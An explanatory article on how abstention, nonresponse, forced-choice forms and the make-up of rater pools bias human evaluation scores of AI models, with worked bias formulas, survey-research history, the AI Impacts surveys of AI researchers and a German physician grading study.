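# How abstention, nonresponse and the choice of raters affect human evaluation scores of AI models

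## How raters' answers become a score

In human evaluation of an AI model, people judge the model's outputs. A rater may score one answer from 1 to 5, or read two answers side by side and pick the better one. The evaluator then combines many such judgements into an average, a percentage or a ranking. Developers rely on this method where no answer key exists, such as when judging whether a translation reads naturally or a short story is good. They also use the judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and the developer trains a second program (the reward model) to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

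A human evaluation score depends on the AI model, but also on whom the evaluator asked, who answered, which items they declined to judge and which options the form offered. Who gives the ratings is a separate question from what those people reward. Two equally careful raters may give different ratings because one values accuracy and the other a friendly tone.

### From a population to an average

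An evaluator should start by defining a target population, the people whose judgement the score is meant to represent. This could be every user of a chatbot or every licensed radiologist in a country. Evaluators can rarely ask everyone in that population, so they invite people they can reach, such as customers who have just closed a chat window or workers on a crowdsourcing site. Only some respond, and they form the rater pool. Each rater sees some items (an item is one answer, or one pair of answers, to judge), rates most of them and may skip a few. The evaluator then averages the ratings that were given.

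*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this path by describing each possible rating with the rater's traits, the content being rated, and a yes-or-no variable for whether the rater completed the job. Two things can then go wrong. First, the mix of raters and content may differ from the mix in real use. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, for example, while the users of a healthcare chatbot might be mostly older women. Second, completion may depend on the rater or the content, as when crowdworkers opt out of rating disturbing text. Raters also drop out of the data when they abandon the task halfway or when the evaluator excludes them for failing an attention check.

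*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) illustrates these losses. It compared 28 AI models and weighted the scores to census figures for the United States and the United Kingdom. The raters all came from Prolific, the authors' employer, which recruits paid participants for online studies, so anyone who had never joined Prolific was excluded. The 23,404 participants each chose a topic, chatted with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or a tie on five measures. A monitoring program flagged lazy messages, and participants with three warnings had to leave, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. Letting participants choose the topic also limited which tasks were tested. Requests for information made up 71.5% of the conversations and requests for technical help only 2.4%, so a model that was especially good at fixing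 software had few chances to show it.

Nonresponse and abstention occur at different points in this process. Nonresponse means that someone who was asked to rate, or had the chance to, gives no rating at all. Abstention means that a rater sees an item but declines to judge it, by choosing "abstain", "unsure" or "cannot compare", or by skipping it. Survey researchers make a similar distinction between unit nonresponse, where all of a person's data is missing, and item nonresponse, where only part is. When raters abstain, the evaluator knows who passed over which item and can look for a pattern, but with nonresponse the evaluator may not even know how many people gave no rating.

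Researchers often fail to report that count. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of 421 studies that applied language software to student evaluations of teaching, found enough information to work out the response rate (the share of those asked who answer) in only 25 of them. Of the 90 studies that explained how they handled missing data, 68 deleted the incomplete cases. Those studies concern teachers rather than AI models, but economists also often delete incomplete data. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, cite a count in which nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals reported missing data, and about 70% of those dropped the affected observations.

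### When silence distorts the average

Dropping missing ratings is harmless only when they are missing by chance. The statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds in 1976, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section on his scheme, illustrates them with a weighing scale. If the battery dies, weights go missing whatever the objects weigh, as ratings do when a survey server crashes for an hour. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, anyone who recorded the surface can allow for the pattern. The same applies when one age group answers more often than others and the raters' ages are recorded. If the scale fails more often on heavy objects, the loss depends on the weight itself. Ratings go missing in this way when satisfied users answer more often than annoyed ones.

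After the server crash, the remaining ratings are still a random draw from all of them. Their average is less precise, but it has no tendency to land too high or too low. When satisfied users answer more often, the average does have such a tendency, and its size follows from a short piece of algebra. The true mean is the mean of those who answered times their share, plus the mean of those who did not times theirs. Subtract that from the observed mean and what remains is the formula that Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, give in their guide for survey researchers:

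bias = share who did not answer × (mean of those who answered − mean of those who did not)

Suppose 15% of a chatbot's users answer a survey and rate the chatbot 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other 85% would have rated it 3.2. The mean for all users would be 0.15 × 4.2 + 0.85 × 3.2 = 3.35, so the published 4.2 is 0.85 points too high. This difference between the observed score and the score of the whole intended group is called a selection effect when it is caused by who or what ends up in the ratings.

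This can happen even if everyone answers truthfully. Suppose that, of 2,000 users, 1,175 would give a 5 and 825 would give a 1. If 240 of the satisfied users and 60 of the dissatisfied ones answer, the survey produces exactly the figures above. The response rates are about 20% and 7%, which is not an extreme difference. Koch and Blohm also give a second version of the formula, in which the bias is the covariance between people's ratings and their chance of answering (a measure of how far the two rise together), divided by the average chance of answering. Here that is 0.1275 divided by 0.15, which is again 0.85. If there is no link between opinion and answering, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

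A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. If the company surveys 200,000 users instead of 2,000 and the two camps answer at the same rates as before, it collects 30,000 ratings, and they still average 4.2. The margin of error shrinks from about 0.18 points to about 0.02, but the average is just as biased. More ratings do reduce noise. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports simulated evaluations at Google Research, which found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. Adding raters helps measure disagreement within a pool, but it doesn't correct selection bias if they are recruited the same way.

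A low response rate doesn't prove a score wrong, because it determines only one of the formula's two factors. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measured bias. In one comparison, a quick telephone-style poll with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one with a 50% response rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 questions. But a Belgian health survey with a 61.4% response rate put the share of people in poor health 19% lower than a census with a 96.5% response rate.

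Nonresponse probably biases product ratings more than general opinion polls, because people's feelings about a product give them a reason to rate it. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, though. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people with extreme opinions, good or bad, write online reviews more often than people with moderate ones. If people at both extremes are equally likely to respond, the average may hardly change while opinion looks far more divided than it is.

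### Worst-case bounds

The 3.2 in the example was made up. In practice, the evaluator knows only that 15% of users answered, with a mean of 4.2. The ends of the scale still limit the true mean. If all the users who didn't answer would have given a 1, the mean is 0.15 × 4.2 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.48. If they would all have given a 5, it is 0.63 + 4.25 = 4.88. The ratings alone can't narrow this range. Chen and colleagues give the general rule that, on a scale from 1 to M, the gap between the bounds is (M − 1) times the missing share, which here is 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 points.

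A range from 1.48 to 4.88 is close to useless as an estimate, and mostly shows how much of a published figure rests on assumption. Bounds are more informative when fewer people are missing. In *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, Horowitz and Manski (1995) used a US survey of 6,812 young adults, of whom 4,332 reported having a job in 1991, 1,224 reported having none, and 1,256 gave no answer. Among those who answered, 78.0% had a job. Without any assumption about the others, the true rate lies between 63.6% and 82.1%. That range spans 18 points, while sampling error at either end was little more than one percentage point, so Horowitz and Manski call sampling variation "a second-order concern". They trace the idea of such bounds to a 1954 critique of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, and regret that later statisticians did not pursue it.

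Outside information can narrow the range. Chen and colleagues had language models read customer-service transcripts and estimate how each customer felt, including customers who left no rating. In partly simulated tests, these estimates made the range about 89% narrower. The method assumes that, among customers with the same true opinion and the same recorded background, the language model's estimate is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating.

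### Ways to treat an abstention

Abstentions pose the same problem on a smaller scale, and the evaluator has to explicitly choose a rule for handling them. Suppose raters judge 100 answers from each of two AI models. They call 60 of model A's answers correct and 20 wrong, and abstain on 20. They call 66 of model B's answers correct and 24 wrong, and abstain on 10.

| Rule for abstentions | Model A | Model B | Leader |
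|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% (60 of 80) | 73% (66 of 90) | A |
| Count each as a failure | 60% | 66% | B |
| Count each as a half | 70% | 71% | B, barely |
| Report them as their own category | 60% correct, 20% wrong, 20% abstained | 66% correct, 24% wrong, 10% abstained | reader decides |

The raters' judgements are the same in every row. Each of the first three rules relies on a guess about the answers that raters didn't judge. Dropping abstentions treats those answers as if they were as good as the judged ones, counting abstentions as failures treats them all as wrong, and counting each abstention as a half treats each answer as equally likely to be right or wrong. Reporting abstentions as a separate category requires no guess, but it doesn't give a single number to rank models by, which may be why evaluators seldom report only that.

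The sensible guess depends on what the abstention meant. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) let physicians choose "Abstain" when they lacked the medical expertise to judge an answer confidently. Counting these abstentions as failures would lower the AI model's score because of the physicians' lack of expertise. Philipp and colleagues dropped abstentions and took the majority judgment of the remaining physicians. An answer can therefore count toward the score with fewer physicians judging it. Physicians abstained more on hard questions, so a narrower group judged those answers.

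The half-point rule is common in contests between two models. Petrova and colleagues score a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Their form offered "A better", "Tie" and "B better", but not "I can't tell". Raters chose a tie in 10% of cases when naming an overall winner, and in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suspect that ordinary conversations seldom reveal those qualities. If so, many of the ties were really abstentions, and scoring them as half-points moved every model closer to the middle of the safety ranking.

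In a forced choice, the rater must pick exactly one option, even when two seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, contrast this with asking for a response set, meaning all the options the rater considers reasonable. Suppose 30% of raters find a comment clearly toxic, 30% find it clearly harmless, and 40% could defend either label. If 80% of the undecided raters choose "toxic", the recorded share for that label is 62%. If only 20% of them do, it is 38%. The majority label changes even though the raters' opinions are the same. To capture that some raters find both labels reasonable, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "Maybe" option or asking for the response set.

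### Mixed pools and weights

The score from a mixed pool of raters is the average of its groups' mean scores, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. Suppose lay raters and experts reward different qualities, so that model A gets a mean of 4.0 from lay raters and 3.0 from experts, while model B gets 3.7 and 3.6. If experts supply one in five ratings, A scores 3.80 and B scores 3.68. If they supply three in five, A drops to 3.40 and B scores higher, at 3.64. B ranks first whenever experts supply more than a third of the ratings, even though each group's mean scores stay the same.

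Age had this kind of effect in the Prolific data. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. It ranked second and tenth in the same groups in Britain. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Prolific has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells access to panels sorted by such traits, but Petrova and colleagues have released the data for others to check.

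Weighting is the standard correction for a pool with the wrong mix of raters. The evaluator multiplies each rating by its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the pool. If experts make up 60% of the pool but 20% of the intended audience, each expert rating counts for a third and each lay rating counts double, which returns model A's score to 3.80. A related method weights each rating by the inverse of the rater's estimated chance of giving a rating. Someone with a 2% chance then counts as fifty people, which makes the estimate unstable.

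Weighting can correct only for rater characteristics that the evaluator has recorded. In the example with 2,000 users, suppose that in every age group 20% of satisfied users and 7% of dissatisfied users answer, and that the mix of opinions is the same at every age. Weighting by age then still gives 4.2. The National Research Council describes an education survey in which women answered more often than men, and weighting by sex resolved the problem. It also describes surveys on volunteering, where volunteers answer more readily than non-volunteers within each demographic group, so the usual weights could not remove the excess of volunteers.

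Weights can move an estimate in the wrong direction. When Horowitz and Manski applied the employment survey's own weights, the estimate rose from 78.0% to 79.6%, which implies that 86.7% of the people who gave no answer had jobs. Other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey had been employed less often before leaving. The survey's designers had meant the weights for a larger sample that included special groups, but researchers often used them on this smaller one. Petrova and colleagues weighted by age, ethnicity and politics, and they list gender, education and income among the traits still to add. Weighting by more traits would still require assuming that people on a paid panel judge chatbots the same way as other people who share those traits.

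### Odds ratios and agreement

Some studies report preferences as an odds ratio, which is the odds of one choice divided by the odds of the alternative. A ratio of 1 means no preference. If raters pick text A 60% of the time and text B 40%, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for A and 40/60 = 0.67 for B, and the ratio is 2.25. This makes the preference look larger than it does when reported as a 60–40 split.

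Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same label, and kappa is that figure corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 answers correct and give the same label to 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa can therefore be modest despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. The physicians in the German study had an average pairwise kappa of 0.612. A high kappa doesn't show that the pool of raters is representative, since raters recruited from one narrow group may agree with each other very well.

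Agreement can be low because some raters are consistently harsher than others, and averaging does not always remove the effect. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found such differences when they reanalysed ratings that 15 trained people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models. A summary's score depended partly on who rated it. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the AI models. After adjustment for each rater's severity and use of the scale, two models trained with RLHF scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. This new ranking is suggestive at best, because a joint analysis of all 19 sources failed and a separate statistical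 model was fitted to each, which makes the adjusted scores hard to compare with one another.

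## Surveys with "don't know" options and low response rates

Survey researchers were debating abstention long before people began rating chatbots. The political scientist Philip Converse started the dispute with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers asked, for example, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People were free to decline, because the interviewers had said they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on everything. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side at the next interview, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips.

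Converse noticed that people's answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the predictions would have been less accurate over the longer gap. He concluded that on the power and housing question a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call an answer from someone with no underlying opinion a non-attitude. Christopher Achen disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), arguing that vague questions can make steady opinions look unsteady. Once he allowed for this measurement error, the opinions looked far more stable.

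In a comparison of two AI models, non-attitudes (answers from raters with no real preference) pull the result toward a draw. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference and pick at random, while the rest favour model A by 70 to 30. The recorded result is 62 to 38, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn a weaker preference for A than the other 60% of raters hold.

### Whether to offer "no opinion"

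Offering a "no opinion" option seems to prevent many, though not all, of the opinions people give on subjects they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, tested this by asking Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that hardly anyone had heard of. About 30% gave an opinion when the question didn't mention the option, but only about 10% did when it was mentioned.

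In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) challenged the remedy of offering a "no opinion" option. They suspected that it also attracts people who have an opinion but don't want to make the effort to retrieve it. If the option mainly attracted people without opinions, removing it should make the data noisier, with answers less consistent over time and less sensitive to deliberate changes in the question. Nine experiments within three household surveys showed neither effect. The option was most popular among people who had little education or put little effort into the interview, and on questions that came late. People with little education might have fewer opinions as well as less patience, but the effect of question order is easier to explain by fatigue, since people don't lose their opinions during an interview.

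A Swedish study suggests that some people who choose "no opinion" do have one and others don't. Gilljam and Granberg (1993), in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?*, asked people three questions about nuclear power. Only the first offered a "no opinion" option, and 15% chose it. Only 3% and 4% failed to answer the other two, so most of the people who had claimed no opinion later gave one. Those later answers correctly predicted 76% of their votes on nuclear power, compared with 94% for everyone else. We would expect about 76% if six in ten of them had real opinions that predicted their votes as well as everyone else's did, and the rest gave answers that matched their votes half the time by chance.

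Researchers can sometimes measure how people who abstain would have answered. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, asked Americans to vote for or against a tax to prevent oil spills, and offered some of them a third choice, "would not vote". Counting those abstentions as votes against gave the same split as the form without the third choice. There is no reason to expect the same result when raters abstain on a chatbot's answer, but an evaluator could test this by giving a random half of the raters a form with "can't tell" and the other half a form without it.

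### How AI Impacts recruited its respondents

People who never answer a survey are harder to study than people who choose "no opinion". The research group AI Impacts faced this problem with an October 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for forecasts about AI, not ratings of any model. The survey is useful here because its authors and critics argued openly about its nonresponse, and its authors published enough detail for others to check the arguments. Its most quoted result is that the median researcher put a 5% chance on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

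To recruit participants for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, then looked for their email addresses.

| Stage | People | Final respondents as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | 12.7% |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | 13.8% |
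| Working addresses | 18,459 | 15.0% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 85.0% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 100% |

The published response rate of 15% is a percentage of working addresses. Counting dead addresses as well would lower the rate only slightly here, but it can make a difference in surveys that have many.

Grace and colleagues tried to raise the response rate in ways that would appeal to people regardless of opinion. They offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, found that the paid group responded substantially more often, and then paid everyone. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. They also kept the invitation vague, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. Recipients could still recognise the authors' names or follow links to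 earlier surveys.

Bostrom and Müller had taken the opposite approach in a survey of 2012–13. In the invitation letter, printed with Bostrom and Müller (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they named the subject openly, warned that the results would be valid only if nearly everybody answered, and especially urged people who found the exercise futile to take part. This appeals directly to the people most likely to refuse, but it also tells everyone what the survey is about. People who choose to attend an event on a topic can differ greatly from the members of a profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event answered a version of the extinction question with a median between 40% and 60%. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, though the audience also came from a different population and answered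 a slightly different question more than two years later.

### Checks on who was missing

Grace and colleagues compared public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey sent to 2,652 machine-learning authors. Respondents to that survey had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) and worked in academia more often than nonrespondents.

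These gaps would bias the forecasts only if the groups also held different opinions, and mostly they did not. The median risk estimate was 5% in both academia and industry. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 59.0% of those with over 1,000 citations. But researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10%, twice the figure for Europe and North America. People in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, so correcting for that would raise the risk estimate slightly.

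Few people abstained once they had started. On average, 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it, and 90.3% answered the most-skipped question, which was about automating the work of AI researchers. But 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, they could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

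None of these checks can show what the people who didn't answer think. They compare traits that anyone can look up, such as job, sex and citation count, and researchers who share those traits may differ in how worried they are.

### The argument over the missing 85%

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, so they may have ignored the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. Lilly estimated that paying respondents had cost roughly $138,000, and proposed inviting a smaller random sample of perhaps 4,000 people at $100 each. Lilly also noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. At a response rate of 15%, even a moderate difference of opinion between respondents and nonrespondents matters,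 though a low rate alone doesn't prove bias.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in reply how large the bias could plausibly be. He estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, a survey result of 40% concerned might correspond to 20% in reality (the exact figure is 18%). He thought a threefold effect implausible for a survey about "progress in AI". Response rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 1.5-fold, and he took that as a sensible starting guess for differences by opinion. The true share might then be between 30% and 50%.

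However, even a 1.5-fold difference in response rates could change the headline result. Of those who responded, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If such researchers were more than 1.37 times as likely to answer as the others (roughly 17.3% versus 12.7%), the median among all researchers would be below 5%. At a ratio of 1.5, about 48% of all researchers would still give 5% or more, so the finding that a large share of researchers see a real risk is much less sensitive to nonresponse than the exact median.

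Grace said of the proposal to pay more that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Lilly doubted that the drop was more than noise. Asking in person may work better. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at AI conferences, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers, or 40.4%. This excludes people who refused on the spot, so the true response rate was lower.

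AI Impacts also considered people who decline to take part because of their views. In its 2024 round, it invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned not wanting to contribute to the consequences they expected from such research. AI Impacts suggests that people's views might account for about 10% of refusals, though it thinks even that is unlikely. In the 2023 survey, 10% would be about 1,570 people. If all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53% and the median would not change.

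The best reply to lilly is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. The median therefore can't come only from people who were already very worried. However, researchers with little interest in the subject who replied may be more worried than those who did not.

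Two tables in the paper's appendix contradict each other if they describe the same people. One reports that 71% of the respondents who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%. The other gives a median of 5% for the respondents who had thought more. On the separate extinction question, the medians were 9% for those who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less, which is probably the safer comparison.

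Relying on people who have barely considered a question brings back Converse's problem. Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, guessed that many respondents wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Christiano also considered lack of thought a much larger complication than nonresponse. Other answers in the survey support them. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Wording also affected answers to the first question. The estimated date was 34 years away when the survey asked for the probability by a given year, and 17 years away when it asked for the year that matched a given probability. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the extinction risk was minuscule would have entered 0% or 1%. That is a fair argument against reading 5% as a tiny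 number, but it doesn't show that people had an estimate before the survey asked for one. For the same reason, the 96% answer rate can be read as a sign that few people withheld their opinions or that people without opinions answered anyway.

### What a small correlation costs

Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how much a link between opinion and answering reduces the value of a survey. His starting point is equivalent to the covariance formula for nonresponse bias in the first section. Give each person a 1 for answering and a 0 for not answering, and let f be the share who answer. The standard deviation of those ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so dividing the covariance by f gives

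error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole group. The formula is an identity, which means that it holds exactly for any survey in which people report their opinions accurately.

A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of randomly chosen respondents that would do as well as the actual survey:

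n = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For a survey with a 15% response rate and a correlation of 0.05, the calculation is (0.15/0.85)/0.05², or about 71. If the survey of AI researchers had that correlation, its 2,778 answers would be worth about 71 from a random sample in which everyone replied. On a yes-or-no question that splits researchers evenly, the usual margin of error is about 2 percentage points for 2,778 people and about 12 for 71.

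A correlation of 0.05 can come from a difference in response rates that would be hard to notice. With opinion evenly split, it arises when 16.8% of one camp and 13.2% of the other respond. Christiano's 1.5-fold difference, with 40% of respondents concerned, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, which makes the survey only as accurate as one of 25 random respondents. In the chatbot example from the first section, where 20% of satisfied users and 7% of dissatisfied ones answered, the correlation is 0.18, and the 300 answers are only as accurate as about five from random users.

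| Response rate | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 526 | 21 | 5 |
| 15% | 1,765 | 71 | 18 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 400 | 100 |

The formula doesn't include the number of answers, so inviting more people doesn't help if the response rate and the correlation stay the same.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. One survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll gave reliable estimates with only about 1,000 responses a week from a carefully recruited panel.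 Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. Because it reached only about one adult in a thousand each week, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated was enough to cause the error.

Bradley and colleagues could compute the correlation because the government had counted how many people were vaccinated. No such record exists of what AI researchers believe, so the 0.05 above is an illustration, not an estimate. For most ratings of AI models, too, the survey is the only measurement of opinion.

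### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

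The lower response rate makes the survey more sensitive to selection. At a correlation of 0.05, a 10% response is as informative as about 44 random respondents instead of 71. This matters for the most striking change, a rise in the median extinction risk from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10% across three versions of the question, with 47% on the most general version. In 2024, the figure for the three versions together was 51%. Because people favour round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half, so a shift of a few points can double the median. Such a shift could come from a real change of mind or from a slightly stronger tendency for worried researchers to reply.

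Some selection happens before anyone sends an invitation. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used to compile the invitation list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Blake similarly argued on the forum that people become AI researchers partly because they think AI is promising. Even a 100% response rate would not remove that bias if the survey is meant to represent everyone with relevant knowledge.

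### When nobody counts the invited

Meng's formula uses the share of people who answered, which is unknown for some recent surveys about AI systems. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026), a survey about programming with AI tools, recruited through student email, blogging platforms and programming communities on Reddit, Discord and Slack. It states that a response rate "cannot be computed" because nobody knows how many people saw the posts. It analyzes answers from 48 respondents, who described their own experience and did not rate particular outputs.

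Researchers who send targeted invitations can count them, and should report the number so that readers can calculate the response rate. For *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), researchers emailed specialists and asked them to judge what capacities language models have. They used 16 expert surveys on language models, only six of them complete. Their suggestions for future rounds include stating the sampling strategy explicitly and checking whether answers differ between demographic groups. The number of invitations matters a great deal here, because 16 responses would be a response rate of 80% if 20 specialists received the email, but only 8% if 200 did.

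The most direct example of experts rating AI output comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that added AI-written reviews to its usual peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire attached to every review, human or AI, and open to authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee them. It drew 5,834 responses. The organisers claim "strong statistical significance" for these but also warn of self-selection. If the correlation between responding and the rating given were 0.05, the responses would be about as informative as 21 random ones at a 5% response rate, or 400 at a 50% rate, so the total alone is little evidence of accuracy.

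Having the same people rate both AI and human reviews helps with some biases. If generous raters respond more often, they raise the scores of both kinds of review, and the difference stays about the same. Attitudes to AI can still bias the difference, because an enthusiast may score AI reviews higher and human reviews no differently. The AAAI respondents said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful and found them better than expected. A follow-up survey could check for nonresponse bias by asking a random sample of nonrespondents the same question about expectations, and contacting them repeatedly until most had answered.

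## Physicians allowed to abstain when grading medical answers

Abstention is easier to study than nonresponse because it leaves a record of each item that a rater declined to judge. Philipp and colleagues collected these records for MedQADE, their set of German medical questions, so readers can trace the abstentions most of the way from the physicians' forms to the published scores.

The questions come from Ankizin, a flashcard collection that German medical students use to prepare for their second state examination. Each card is a sentence with one gap, such as "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". Five AI models filled the gap on 26,598 cards. Philipp and colleagues selected 3,800 of these cards for grading, for a total of 19,000 answers. Physicians labelled each answer Correct, Incorrect or Abstain, and also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They could see the flashcard's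 answer but were instructed not to use it as a grading key.

Under the guidelines, physicians were to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently, and to mark vague answers as incorrect. For example, "0" was incorrect for the universal donor's blood type because the answer had to be "0 negative".

All ten physicians graded the same 200 questions. For each of the other 3,600, two of nine physicians graded the answers, and the tenth also graded if the first two left any of the five answers without a majority. All ten were coauthors of the study, and eight worked in neurology departments. The examination covers far more than neurology, so an "expert rater" here is a physician of any specialty, who may be grading questions well outside their own field.

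### Who abstained

Philipp and colleagues grouped the questions by their average difficulty rating and worked out how often each physician abstained in each group.

| Difficulty group | Questions | Median abstention rate | Middle half of physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1,802 | 2.68% | 0.81% to 4.12% |
| Second | 1,266 | 4.73% | 1.60% to 12.73% |
| Third | 572 | 5.97% | 2.93% to 33.04% |
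| Hardest | 160 | 13.74% | 7.48% to 41.33% |

The median rises about fivefold, but physicians also differed widely from one another. On the hardest questions, roughly a quarter of the panel abstained more than 41% of the time and another quarter less than 7.5%. Each physician graded only about 42 of these questions on average, so the individual rates are rough. The rates in the third group are more reliable, with about 160 questions per physician, and they also vary widely.

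Some physicians may have abstained more often because they knew less about the topics they were given. Others may have known as much as their colleagues but wanted to be surer before giving a grade. The abstention rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The instructions set no threshold for "confidently", and the physicians did not discuss or practise the task together, so each had to choose their own.

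The link between difficulty and abstention also arises partly because the same physicians rated the questions' difficulty and graded the answers. Someone who doesn't know a topic is likely to call the question hard and to abstain on the answers. When two physicians graded a question, it entered the hardest group only if both called it hard. Agreement on difficulty was poor in the shared core (0.208, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), so another pair of physicians would often have put the same question in a different group.

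### Labels that rest on one vote

Philipp and colleagues dropped abstentions before taking the majority, so some labels rest on fewer votes than others. Their counts imply that a single remaining vote was enough to set a label. Adding the tenth physician's votes turned 120 answers that already had a majority into ties. If the first two physicians had agreed on an answer, a third vote could at worst have made the result 2 to 1, so a tie was possible only if one of them had voted and the other had abstained or left no usable rating.

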